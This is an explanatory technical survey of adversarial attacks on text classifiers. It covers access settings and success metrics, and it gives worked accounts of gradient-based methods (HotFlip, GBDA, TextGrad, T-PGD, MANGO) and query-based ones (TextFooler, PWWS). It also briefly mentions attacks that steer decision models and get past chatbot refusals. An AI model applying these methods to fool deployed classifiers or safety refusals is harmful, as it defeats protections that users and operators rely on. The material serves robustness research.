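# Black-box and white-box attacks on text models: how uneven the research is, and whether combining them does more damage

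## What can the attacker see, and how is the damage measured?

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model errs on it, although a human reader would still give the original answer. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers had found adversarial examples for simple spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently worked out how to produce them for neural networks. Most early work was on images. *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) dates the move to text to 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to passages that a model had to answer questions about.

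Adding a single letter to a text can change how a model classifies it. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) attacked a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. BERT is the target model, meaning the model under attack. It correctly labels the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes it label the review positive, though any reader would still see the review as negative.

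### Loss, embeddings and gradients

How an attacker finds such a word depends on how much of the model the attacker can see. A neural network computes with numbers, so it first uses a table to convert each word, or fragment of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. It then processes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers fixed during training (its weights), to produce a confidence score for each possible label.

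The loss measures how far this output is from the correct answer. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, includes the review "the acting is amateurish", which the target model correctly labels negative with 63.7% confidence. The loss is −ln(0.637), or about 0.45. When one attack misspells the last word as "aateurish", the model labels the review positive with 91.2% confidence. That leaves 8.8% for negative, so the loss rises to about 2.43. Nearly every attack searches for edits that increase the loss.

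The gradient makes the search much less blind. For each number in each embedding, it gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number moved slightly. Developers use gradients with respect to the weights to bring the loss down in training; an attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input and goes the other way. Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's problem, in essence, as

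$$\max_{x'} \; L(F(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') < \epsilon$$

where F is the model, L the loss, x the original input, y its correct label and x′ the altered input. D measures the distance between the two versions, and ε is the most distance the attacker may use. This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and lowers the loss for that answer instead. With only two labels the two goals coincide.

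An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that raises the loss. In text, a slightly changed embedding usually matches no word, so the attacker can use the gradient only to guide a choice among real words or characters.

### From full access to none

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the loss and its gradients at will. NIST defines the setting more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and gives the main reason for studying it, which is to test a system against the worst-case adversary. Attackers also do have the weights of any model whose developer has published them.

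In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the target model's outputs. Each query consists of one input sent to the model and one output read back. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can see that an edit lowered the right label from 90% to 70% and keep that edit, even though the answer has not yet changed. Attacks that use these scores are called score-based, and they still work on recent systems. The attack in *JevBreak* (2026) appends text to the evidence that a decision-making model reads, and uses only the returned label probabilities. Across seven models, it steered between 32% and 99% of initially correct decisions to a wrong option chosen by the attacker, with a median of 17 to 72 queries per successful attack.

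A service that returns only the final label reveals much less. The label stays "negative" until an edit flips it, so the attacker cannot tell a nearly successful edit from a useless one. Researchers call these attacks label-only, decision-based or hard-label. Queries cost money and take time, and thousands of near-identical inputs may attract attention, so a fair description of a black-box attack includes the number of queries. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to Attack* that one recent score-based attack needed more than 2,000 queries on average for a single adversarial example. More recent work, such as *LBA* (2026), designs label-only attacks for tight query budgets.

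An attacker with no access to the target model can still work on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns and uses as a stand-in. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to make adversarial examples and hopes that they transfer, meaning that they also succeed against the target. (Some attackers first train the surrogate on the target's answers, which requires querying the target.) Transfer can be inconsistent. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, made twelve variants of a negative sentence about a company's finances, each with one word changed. Eleven of them flipped BERT's answer, one flipped that of its close relative RoBERTa, and none flipped that of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. This is only one example, but it shows how much models of the same family can differ.

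Zang and colleagues put "blind" attacks at the far end. These attacks, such as random misspellings or automatic paraphrases, use no information about any particular target. The researchers judged the success rates of most of them unsatisfactory.

"Grey-box" describes attacks between white-box and black-box, but authors use the term in incompatible ways. NIST applies it to a range of partial knowledge, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its weights, or the weights but not the training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls attacks grey-box if they read the model's scores, and black-box only if they are restricted to final predictions. It therefore classes TextFooler, a well-known attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, as grey-box. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu,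 Zhong and colleagues, 2021) lists TextFooler as black-box and reserves "grey-box" for an attack that has full access to the target while it trains a text generator and needs none afterwards. Chiramal and Soh use the term to mean that they test their edits on surrogates. Surveys of attacks on images add further senses. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) applies the term to any transfer attack, and *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) applies it to an attacker who knows the classifier but not its defence.

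Researchers use "grey box" inconsistently because access varies along several scales at once (the weights, the training data, the defences, the detail of the output, and how long access lasts), and each group applies the term to the middle of whichever scale matters to its own method. "Black box" is also used loosely, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends that anyone who uses the term specify exactly how much access they allow. Terms such as "score-based" and "label-only" describe access more precisely than "grey box" does.

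### Counting the damage

Two measures of damage are most common, and they have different denominators. TextAttack is an open-source library for running published attacks on text models. Its documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* works through an example in which DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, is tested on 200 film reviews. The target is an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word.

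Without any attack, the model classifies 157 of the 200 correctly. The other 43 are wrong already, so the attack leaves them alone. Of the 157, it breaks 128 and fails on 29. Then:

- attack success rate = 128 / 157 = 81.5%
- accuracy under attack = 29 / 200 = 14.5%

Leaving the 43 out of the first figure makes the starting rate zero by construction, so an attack gets no credit for errors that the model would have made anyway (*Antares-Smaug*, 2026).

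Accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail, here 78.5% × 18.5%. It therefore depends on both the strength of the attack and the quality of the model. If the model had started at 95% accuracy, the same attack success rate would have left it with about 17.5%, and it would have looked more robust despite resisting the same share of attacks. Comparing accuracy under attack across models requires their starting accuracies too.

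TextAttack also logs how many queries an attack makes and how many words it changes. In this run, a successful attack took 32.7 queries on average and changed 15.5% of the words, or about three words in reviews that averaged 19.

### Limits on the edits

That last figure matters because an attacker who can change the text without limit can reach a 100% success rate against any competent classifier. Xu and colleagues give the example of changing "the movie is great" to "the movie is awful". The prediction flips, as it should, because the meaning has changed. Published attacks sometimes succeed this way. One example in *TCAB* replaces the last word of "the acting is amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and the model correctly labels the new sentence positive.

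An altered text must at least keep the class label of the original, a condition that *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls validity. Morris and colleagues describe four kinds of limit that attacks impose for this and related aims, and illustrate them with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the limit on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the limit on grammar. A version full of stray symbols and digits differs from the original by too many characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but would make a reader suspicious. Which limits apply depends on the attacker's situation. A plagiarist trying to get past a checker needs grammatical prose, while people who download a pirated PDF may not care that someone has visibly tampered with it.

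The edit budget, the share of words or characters that an attack may change, is the easiest limit to state. Zang and colleagues multiply the permitted share by the number of words and round down, so a 15% budget on a 20-word review allows three substitutions. Unless two attacks have the same budget, it is hard to tell which one searches better. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), for example, a new attack lowers accuracy more than two rivals do but typically changes almost twice as many words, so some of its advantage may come from the extra edits.

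Meaning is harder to check, since an attack that tries hundreds of candidates cannot ask a person about each one. Attacks instead estimate it by comparing the embeddings of the old and new word, or of the whole sentence before and after the edit, and reject any edit whose similarity falls below a threshold. Morris and colleagues found that the choice of threshold can decide the result. They asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 meant "strongly agree". The average was 3.28, compared with 2.70 for an attack by Alzantot and colleagues that uses a genetic algorithm.

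They then kept TextFooler's search procedure but tightened its limits until they matched human judgment. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the threshold for whole sentences to 0.98, and ran a grammar checker on each edit. They tested the attacks against BERT on three sets of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and MR) and on SNLI and MNLI, two sets of sentence pairs for which the model predicts whether one sentence follows from the other.

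| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, tightened limits | Human score for meaning, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05, 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37, 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

Most of the drop came from the word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%; removing only the grammar checker brought it to 15.0%. TextFooler's original success rates therefore depended heavily on a loose definition of a synonym.

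The same loose limits had also distorted the comparison between two attacks. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than Alzantot's group did for its genetic attack, which required a word similarity of 0.75. When both attacks were run on MR under the same limits, the genetic attack had the higher success rate, by about four percentage points under the loose limits and 1.4 under the tight ones, though it used more than forty times as many queries.

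Automatic thresholds still need to be checked against human judgment. The similarity model used in *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla text, can overestimate how well very short texts keep their meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), an attack scored well on automatic measures, but human judges found that 7% of the sampled texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Those samples came from a single dataset, and nearly all targeted a model trained to resist attacks, so the proportions may not hold for easier targets.

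Asking people to label an altered text is a more direct test than asking them about its meaning. If they still give the original label, the text meets the definition of an adversarial example, even if it reads oddly. For *LBA*, ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 altered texts per attack and dataset.

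## How do attacks use gradients on text?

The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, uses the gradient to change every pixel of an image by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The effects add up over thousands of pixels. The group used it to make a network label a panda as a gibbon, although people could not see any change in the picture.

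Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, tried the same method on text. Their target model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes and reads them one character at a time. It receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character present and 0s elsewhere. The method changed the model's answer for a description of a Suzuki motorcycle from "means of transportation" to "company", but the description now contained "TheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle", in which every space had turned into a letter. When the researchers altered only the characters with the largest gradients, the text still contained the misspelled phrase "purboce matorcycle".

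Gradients are hard to use on text because characters and words are discrete. After a small gradient step, the attacker has to move to a real character or word to get text back, and that move may be far longer than the original step or go in another direction. The same problem arises with tokens, the words and word fragments into which most current models split text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) still calls optimising over discrete tokens a central difficulty.

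Liang and colleagues fell back on using gradients to choose which phrase to insert and where, and worked out for themselves how to make the edit read naturally. They marked the 50 characters with the largest gradients in each training text, collected the phrases in which these clustered, and counted which phrases came up most often for each class. For buildings, the top phrase was "historic". Inserting that word into an entry about Uganda's stock exchange changed the model's classification from "company", with 99.7% confidence, to "building", with 88.6%.

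### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, automated the choice of the edit itself. Their attack starts from the fact that a smooth function looks almost straight if one stays close enough to a point. If the attacker moves the embedding at position *i* by a small amount *d*, the loss changes by about $g_i \cdot d$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at that position and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Replacing a word moves its embedding by the new embedding minus the old one, so

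$$\Delta L \approx g_i \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues write this estimate with one-hot vectors. They represent a character swap, which they call a flip, as a vector with −1 at the old character's entry and +1 at the new one's. The estimate is the gradient at the new entry minus the gradient at the old one. The two versions agree because multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one row. *OutFlip* (2021) uses the same formula for whole words.

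The estimate saves a great deal of computation. A text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70 allow 6,900 single swaps, and an attacker would have to run the model once for each to learn the exact losses. HotFlip needs only one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss at every position. It can then score each swap with one subtraction.

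The model labels the review from the previous section, "the acting is amateurish", negative with a loss of 0.45. In this simplified example, each embedding has two numbers instead of hundreds, "amateurish" is at (1, 1), and the gradient there is (2, 1). The attacker has two candidate replacements, "clumsy" at (3, 1) and "unpolished" at (1.5, 1.5).

- For "clumsy" the move is (2, 0), and the estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4.
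- For "unpolished" the move is (0.5, 0.5), and the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.

HotFlip would choose "clumsy". The direction and length of the move both matter, so *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) recommends this product over cosine similarity, which ignores length.

One swap is often not enough, so HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the best few partly edited texts (ten in the main experiment), computes a new gradient for each, and extends them by one more edit. The score of a sequence of edits is the sum of the estimates for each edit, computed on the text just before that edit. HotFlip treats inserting a character as a series of swaps, because every later character in the word shifts by one place. Deletion is also a series of swaps, with the characters shifting the other way. Longer series would score higher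 just because they contain more swaps, so the attack divides the score by the length of the vector that represents the combined change.

Changing a single character is sometimes enough to change the model's classification. A news item described the mood in Soweto as the township turned 100, and the model classified it as world news with 57% confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", the model classified it as science and technology with 95% confidence.

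Replacing whole words is harder than changing characters, because a reader can still understand a word with a typo, but a different word can change the meaning. The word version of HotFlip therefore accepts a replacement only if it is the same part of speech as the original and their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It doesn't replace function words such as "the" or swap a word for another form of itself. Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the film reviews that the model had classified correctly.

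### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the loss keeps climbing at the same rate all the way from the old word to the new one. Suppose that it actually bends, so that a move of (*a*, *b*) gives a loss of

$$L = 0.45 + 2a + b - a^2$$

At the starting point this has the gradient used above, (2, 1), so HotFlip's estimates stay the same. The true results are very different.

| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | True change | Confidence in "negative" afterwards |
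|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy | 4.00 | 0.00 | 64% |
| unpolished | 1.50 | 1.25 | 18% |

On the way to "clumsy", the loss rises, peaks halfway and falls back to where it began. Swapping in "clumsy" therefore achieves nothing despite its higher estimate, while the other word flips the label. The estimate also tends to favour distant words, because a longer move in the same direction gets a higher score, and a straight-line approximation is least accurate for those words.

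Real models are also nonlinear, so a gradient can misjudge the effect of a change. Liang and colleagues changed "film" to "flim" in an entry about a comedy, and the model went from 99.6% confidence in "film" to 99.0% in "company". HotFlip's formula, applied to the gradients they published for those letters, predicts that the loss for the correct label would rise by 0.07. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the label's probability, it actually rose from 0.004 to at least 4.6, more than sixty times the predicted increase. When a model is almost certain of the correct label, its loss is close to zero and nearly flat, so the gradient is tiny even if a small change to the text would raise the loss sharply. The estimate did correctly predict that the loss would rise. A search that only ranks candidates can tolerate errors in size as long as the order is right, but in the invented example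 the order was wrong.

Roth and colleagues name a second assumption, that the rest of the text stays fixed while the attacker scores one position. If the attacker changes five words at once using a single gradient, each estimate ignores the other four changes. HotFlip avoids much of this problem by computing a new gradient after each edit. Roth and colleagues think that neither assumption holds in most cases, but note that the searches usually find an adversarial example anyway. Some later attacks use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, which they then check by running the model.

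### Optimising probabilities: GBDA

The other way around the obstacle is to choose words only at the end. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), which searches for a probability distribution over texts rather than a single adversarial text. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient methods work on them.

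GBDA keeps a table of scores, Θ, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the model's vocabulary. A standard function called softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1. The model then receives an average of the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e_j$$

If the position in the toy example is 70% "amateurish" and 30% "unpolished", the model gets 0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (1.5, 1.5) = (1.15, 1.15). No word has this embedding, but the layers above the embedding table can still process it. Shifting a little probability from the old word to the new one changes the loss at a rate equal to HotFlip's estimate. HotFlip computes that rate once and swaps the word in one step, whereas GBDA makes a small shift, recomputes the rate and can change direction before it reaches "clumsy".

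A weighted average brings a danger of its own. The optimiser may settle on a blend that fools the model although none of the words in it would. GBDA counters this by drawing random samples that are close to real text, with a method called Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise $G_{ij}$ to every score and divides by a temperature *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + G_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + G_{iv})/T\big)}$$

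If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 splits the weight 73 to 27, and a temperature of 0.1 gives over 99.99% to the first. At low temperatures each sample is therefore nearly a single token, but the formula still has a gradient.

The attack starts close to the original text. Each original token gets a score of 12 or 15 and every other token gets 0, which in a vocabulary of 30,000 gives the original a probability of about 84% or 99%. GBDA then takes 100 steps, with ten samples at each, to lower the sum of three terms:

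$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{margin}} + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \cdot \text{unpredictability} + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cdot \text{dissimilarity}\big]$$

The margin term compares the model's raw score for the correct label with its highest score for any other label. It reaches zero once a wrong label leads by a chosen amount. Raw scores do not flatten out when the model is nearly certain, as the log loss does. For the second term, a separate language model measures how surprising each token is given the tokens before it. The third term uses BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the new text and gives rare tokens more weight. The two λs set how much weight fluency and similarity get relative to fooling the model.

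GBDA produces text only after this, by drawing real tokens from the final probabilities. It runs the model on each draw and stops when the model errs or after 100 draws. A draw may contain the fragments "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may split that word into "juic" and "y". The model then receives different input from the one that the attack tested. Guo and colleagues found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens and measured their results after splitting the text again.

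GBDA penalizes changes in meaning but does not rule them out. In a news item about talks on Turkey's entry into the European Union, it changed the text so that the talks were with Barcelona. Without the fluency term, the text also contained nonsense such as "accessrage negotiations". In another example, published as a success, the first text tells readers to keep pesticides below official water-quality limits, and the second says that "no" maximum value exists. The model correctly labels this pair a contradiction. When GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", the model classified the second text as following from the first. Many readers would agree with that answer, so the text may not be an adversarial example.

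### Choosing places and words together: TextGrad

GBDA optimises a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, even though most successful attacks change only a few words. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is six million scores. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) cuts this down by separating the choice of where to edit from what to put there.

For each position, TextGrad first draws up a candidate set, the replacements it may choose from. It runs the original text through a masked language model, a model trained to fill in blanks, and takes the most likely tokens at each position. Filters then remove antonyms, word fragments and function words. Next, the attack defines two kinds of switch. A site variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attack edits position *i* and 0 if it does not. A replacement variable $u_{ij}$ is 1 if the attack would put candidate *j*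 there. The altered text is

$$x' = (1 - z) \circ x + z \circ \hat{s}(u)$$

where $\hat{s}(u)$ holds the chosen replacements and ∘ means multiplying position by position. Where $z_i$ is 0, the original token stays. The edit budget is a limit on the sum of the site variables. With 50 candidates at each of 200 positions, the attack has 10,200 numbers to optimise.

Switches that can only be 0 or 1 have no useful gradient, so TextGrad lets each one take any value from 0 to 1. It then cycles through three operations.

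1. *Sampling.* The attack treats each relaxed value as a probability and draws 20 definite texts. A site with the value 0.75 gets an edit in about three draws out of four. The model thus always reads real tokens, where GBDA feeds it blends.
2. *Gradient step.* The attack computes the gradient on each of the 20 texts, averages them, and moves the relaxed values in the direction that lowers the attack's loss.
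3. *Projection.* The step may have pushed values out of range or over the budget, so the attack moves to the nearest permitted point.

With a budget of one edit, a step might leave three sites at 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3. Cutting the first back to 1 still leaves a total of 2, which is over budget. TextGrad's projection instead subtracts the same amount from every site, setting any negative values to zero, until the total is 1. Subtracting 0.45 gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Since the site variables act as probabilities, this caps the average number of edits per draw.

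The loss has two parts. One is the gap between the model's raw score for its original answer and its best score for any other, and this part drops to zero as soon as the attack succeeds. The other is a fluency term, which adds up how much less likely each replacement is than the token it displaces, according to the masked language model:

$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i z_i \sum_j u_{ij}\big(\ell_{\text{mlm}}(s_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{mlm}}(x_i)\big)$$

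While the model still answers correctly, both parts influence how the text changes. Once it answers incorrectly, the first part has no effect, and the attack uses its remaining steps to make the text more fluent.

After 20 cycles, TextGrad samples 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent of those that fool the model. If all 20 fail, it starts again from a different point, up to ten times. When Hou and colleagues switched off the sampling in a version without restarts, the attack success rate fell by 6 to 15 percentage points across five datasets.

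### Getting back to real words

Two further attacks convert continuous numbers back to text in different ways. T-PGD, from *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), keeps the image method almost intact. It adds a small disturbance to the embeddings and repeatedly adjusts it along the gradient. If the disturbance grows past a set size, the attack shrinks it back to that limit. To turn the result into text, T-PGD passes the disturbed embeddings through several layers of the network, then through the part of a masked language model that normally fills in blanks, which picks a token for each position based on its context.

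The decoded text may not change for the first few steps. When it doesn't, T-PGD continues from the disturbed embedding instead of returning to the embedding of the decoded word, so the small steps add up until the embedding decodes to a new word. Yuan and colleagues chose small steps because a single long step can lead to the wrong word, as with "clumsy" above. To test whether the gradient mattered, they replaced it with random noise of the same average and spread, and the success rate against BERT fell from 97% to 47%.

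An extra term in the loss penalises perturbations that would leave the decoder unable to rebuild the original sentence. Removing this term raised the attack's success rate to 100%, but the altered texts differed more in meaning from the originals. In these experiments, T-PGD took its gradients from the attackers' own BERT and used only labels from the target, which makes it a transfer attack. The same steps would work with the target's own gradients.

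MANGO, by contrast, keeps GBDA's probabilities and changes the last stage. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, noticed that earlier attacks turn all positions into real tokens at once. Each of these roundings disturbs the loss a little, and the disturbances pile up. MANGO goes through the text one position at a time:

1. It optimises the probabilities, with 100 steps in the first round and half as many in each round after that.
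2. It picks the position where the probabilities are most spread out, since rounding that one will probably do the most damage, and the rest of the text can still adapt.
3. It selects up to five tokens for that position, preferring those that already have a high probability and those that lie in the direction the gradient favours.
4. It computes the full loss with each of them in place, fixes the best one for good, and optimises the remaining positions again.

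A low loss on blended words is poor evidence that an attack will work on real text. Gaiński and Bałazy plotted the loss of three attacks, averaged over nine film reviews. A simple version that optimised plain probabilities and rounded them all at once reached the lowest loss before rounding, but its loss rose sharply when the result was converted to real text. GBDA's near-real samples kept its loss from falling as low, but its loss rose much less in the final conversion. MANGO's loss jumped at each rounding, fell again as the other positions adapted, and ended lowest. Nine reviews is a small sample, but MANGO also did better in a test on 1,000 news items. With the same loss function, it cut BERT's accuracy to 2.7%, compared with 43.7% for the simple version.

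### What each attack needs

All five attacks run backward passes, so they need the weights of a model, either the target or, in T-PGD's experiments, a surrogate. A backward pass also uses memory because the computer must store intermediate results from every layer. In the table, *n* is the number of tokens in the text.

| Attack | What it adjusts | Backward passes | Tokeniser and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
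| HotFlip | One character or word at a time | One per partial text it extends | The target's alphabet or word list; the word version also needs a part-of-speech tagger |
| GBDA | *n* × vocabulary size | 100 steps with 10 samples each | A language model that shares the target's vocabulary |
| TextGrad | *n* × candidates, plus *n* sites | 20 steps with 20 samples each, per start | A masked language model for candidates, and GPT-2 to choose the final text |
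| T-PGD | The *n* embeddings | One per step, on the surrogate in the experiments | A masked language model's decoder and a sentence-similarity model |
| MANGO | *n* × vocabulary size | 100 at first, then fewer after each fixed token | The same kind of language model as GBDA |

The most awkward requirement is that GBDA's language model share the target's vocabulary, because both must accept the same blend of tokens as input. GBDA, TextGrad and MANGO can also only replace tokens, whereas HotFlip can insert and delete characters too.

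More recent papers on attacking text classifiers still rely on these methods or on simpler ones. *PivotAttack* (2026) names HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad in its review of white-box attacks. *WADBERT* (2026), which presents a detector of malicious web requests, includes one white-box attack in its robustness test, which uses the gradient only to decide which words to replace first.

Theory has moved further. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, describe how vulnerable a text is to small changes by comparing two models: the target, and a second one that measures whether the meaning has stayed the same. They treat rewordings near the original as directions *u* in a continuous space and define

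$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}$$

The numerator is approximately the squared distance that the target's representation moves, and the denominator is the same for the meaning model. A high λ* means that some rewording barely moves the meaning model's representation but moves the target's a long way. If the attacker may move the meaning model's representation by at most η, the target's moves by at most η√λ*. If that is less than the distance to the boundary between two labels, no rewording within that limit can flip the answer, as far as the linear approximation holds. An actual attacker still has only a finite list of rewordings, so the continuous theory matches the real search only if that list covers the neighbourhood of the text densely enough.

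*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the backward pass during an attack by predicting the gradient with a simple linear formula from numbers that the model already computes on its forward pass. In a test on prompts that chatbots should refuse, the attack altered embeddings without turning them back into words. It produced about six times as many successes per second as the ordinary fast gradient sign method, although a smaller share of its attempts succeeded. The attacker still needs access to the model's internals and must refit the formula to real gradients for each new model and type of prompt.

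## How do attacks work with queries alone?

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still find out which words matter by querying the model. Most score-based attacks that change words first rank them by how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls when each one is deleted or hidden. They then work down the ranking, trying replacements for each word, until the model's answer changes.

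### Seventeen queries for ten words

Suppose the target model labels the review "The plot is thin and the acting is truly amateurish" negative with 90% confidence. (All scores in this example are invented.) Reading that score takes one query. The attack then sends ten versions of the review, each with a different word missing.

| Word deleted | Confidence in "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| amateurish | 55% | 35 points |
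| thin | 70% | 20 points |
| acting | 85% | 5 points |
| truly | 87% | 3 points |
| plot | 88% | 2 points |
| each of the other five | 89–91% | about 0 |

The attack has now used eleven queries without changing anything. It starts with "amateurish" and tries three replacements, "clumsy" (86%), "inexpert" (71%) and "unpolished" (62%). None of them flips the label, so it keeps "unpolished", which lowered confidence in "negative" the most, and moves on to "thin". With "unpolished" in place, "flimsy" gives 55%, "slender" 41% and "slim" 29%. Either of the last two makes the model answer "positive", so the attack picks the one closer to the original meaning, say "slender". The total is 1 + 10 + 3 + 3 = 17 queries, and the review now reads "The plot is slender and the acting is truly unpolished".

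A text of *W* words with *T* possible replacements each has (*T* + 1)^*W* versions, counting the original. Here that would be 4^10, or just over a million. The attack tests only a small fraction of them because it is greedy, meaning it settles on one word before trying replacements for the next. It therefore never tests whether "clumsy" would have worked well together with some later change.

### TextFooler

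Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which follows this pattern closely. It scores the importance of word *i* as

$$I_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus i})$$

where $F_y$ is the model's confidence in the correct label and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion alone changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for the new label. Suppose that deleting "amateurish" had left "negative" at 45% and raised "positive" from 10% to 55%. The score would be 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, which puts such words well ahead of the rest.

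The attack then drops function words such as "the" from the ranking and treats each remaining word, in order, as follows:

1. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a set of embeddings built for finding synonyms. Jin and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.7, though the version that Morris and colleagues later tested used 0.5.
2. It keeps only candidates that are the same part of speech as the original.
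3. It puts each candidate into the text and discards it if the embedding of the whole text moves too far.
4. It queries the target model with the rest. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one with the highest text similarity. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers confidence most and goes on to the next word.

Only the last step uses queries, but the filters affect how many it needs. When Jin and colleagues removed the text similarity check, the attack had more candidates to choose from and found a successful one sooner. The average number of queries against BERT on MR, the set of short film reviews, fell from 166 to 131, and accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%.

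TextFooler changed an LSTM's answer on one review from negative to positive by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Longer texts need more queries, as these averages for attacks on BERT show.

| Texts | Average words | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 20 | 166 |
| AG News items | 43 | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 1,134 |
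| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 4,403 |

Ranking the words takes about one query per word, so roughly four-fifths of the queries on IMDB go to testing replacements. The number of queries also depends on the target model. Attacking a convolutional network, an older kind of model that is easier to fool, took only 524 queries on the same reviews.

When Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random order but held the share of changed words fixed, accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) let that share vary and found a much smaller effect on the attack's success. On IMDB, a random order still broke 90.5% of texts, compared with 96.4% for the paper's own ranking, but it changed 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%. A good ranking therefore mainly reduces the number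 of words an attack has to change, which matters most when the limit on changes is tight.

### Different rankings and different candidates

A word can be important to the model and still have no useful replacement. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took account of this in an attack known as PWWS. It measures each word's saliency, $S_i$, by replacing the word with a marker for "unknown" and recording the drop in confidence. It also tries every synonym of every word and records the largest drop that any of them causes, $\Delta P_i$. The order of replacement then depends on

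$$H_i = \text{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

Suppose the saliencies in the ten-word review equal the drops in the table. The softmax then gives "amateurish" e^(0.35 − 0.20) = 1.16 times the weight of "thin". The best replacement for "amateurish" lowers confidence by 0.28. If the best one for "thin" lowers it by 0.35 in the original text, "amateurish" scores 1.16 × 0.28 / 0.35 = 0.93 times as much as "thin", so PWWS replaces "thin" first.

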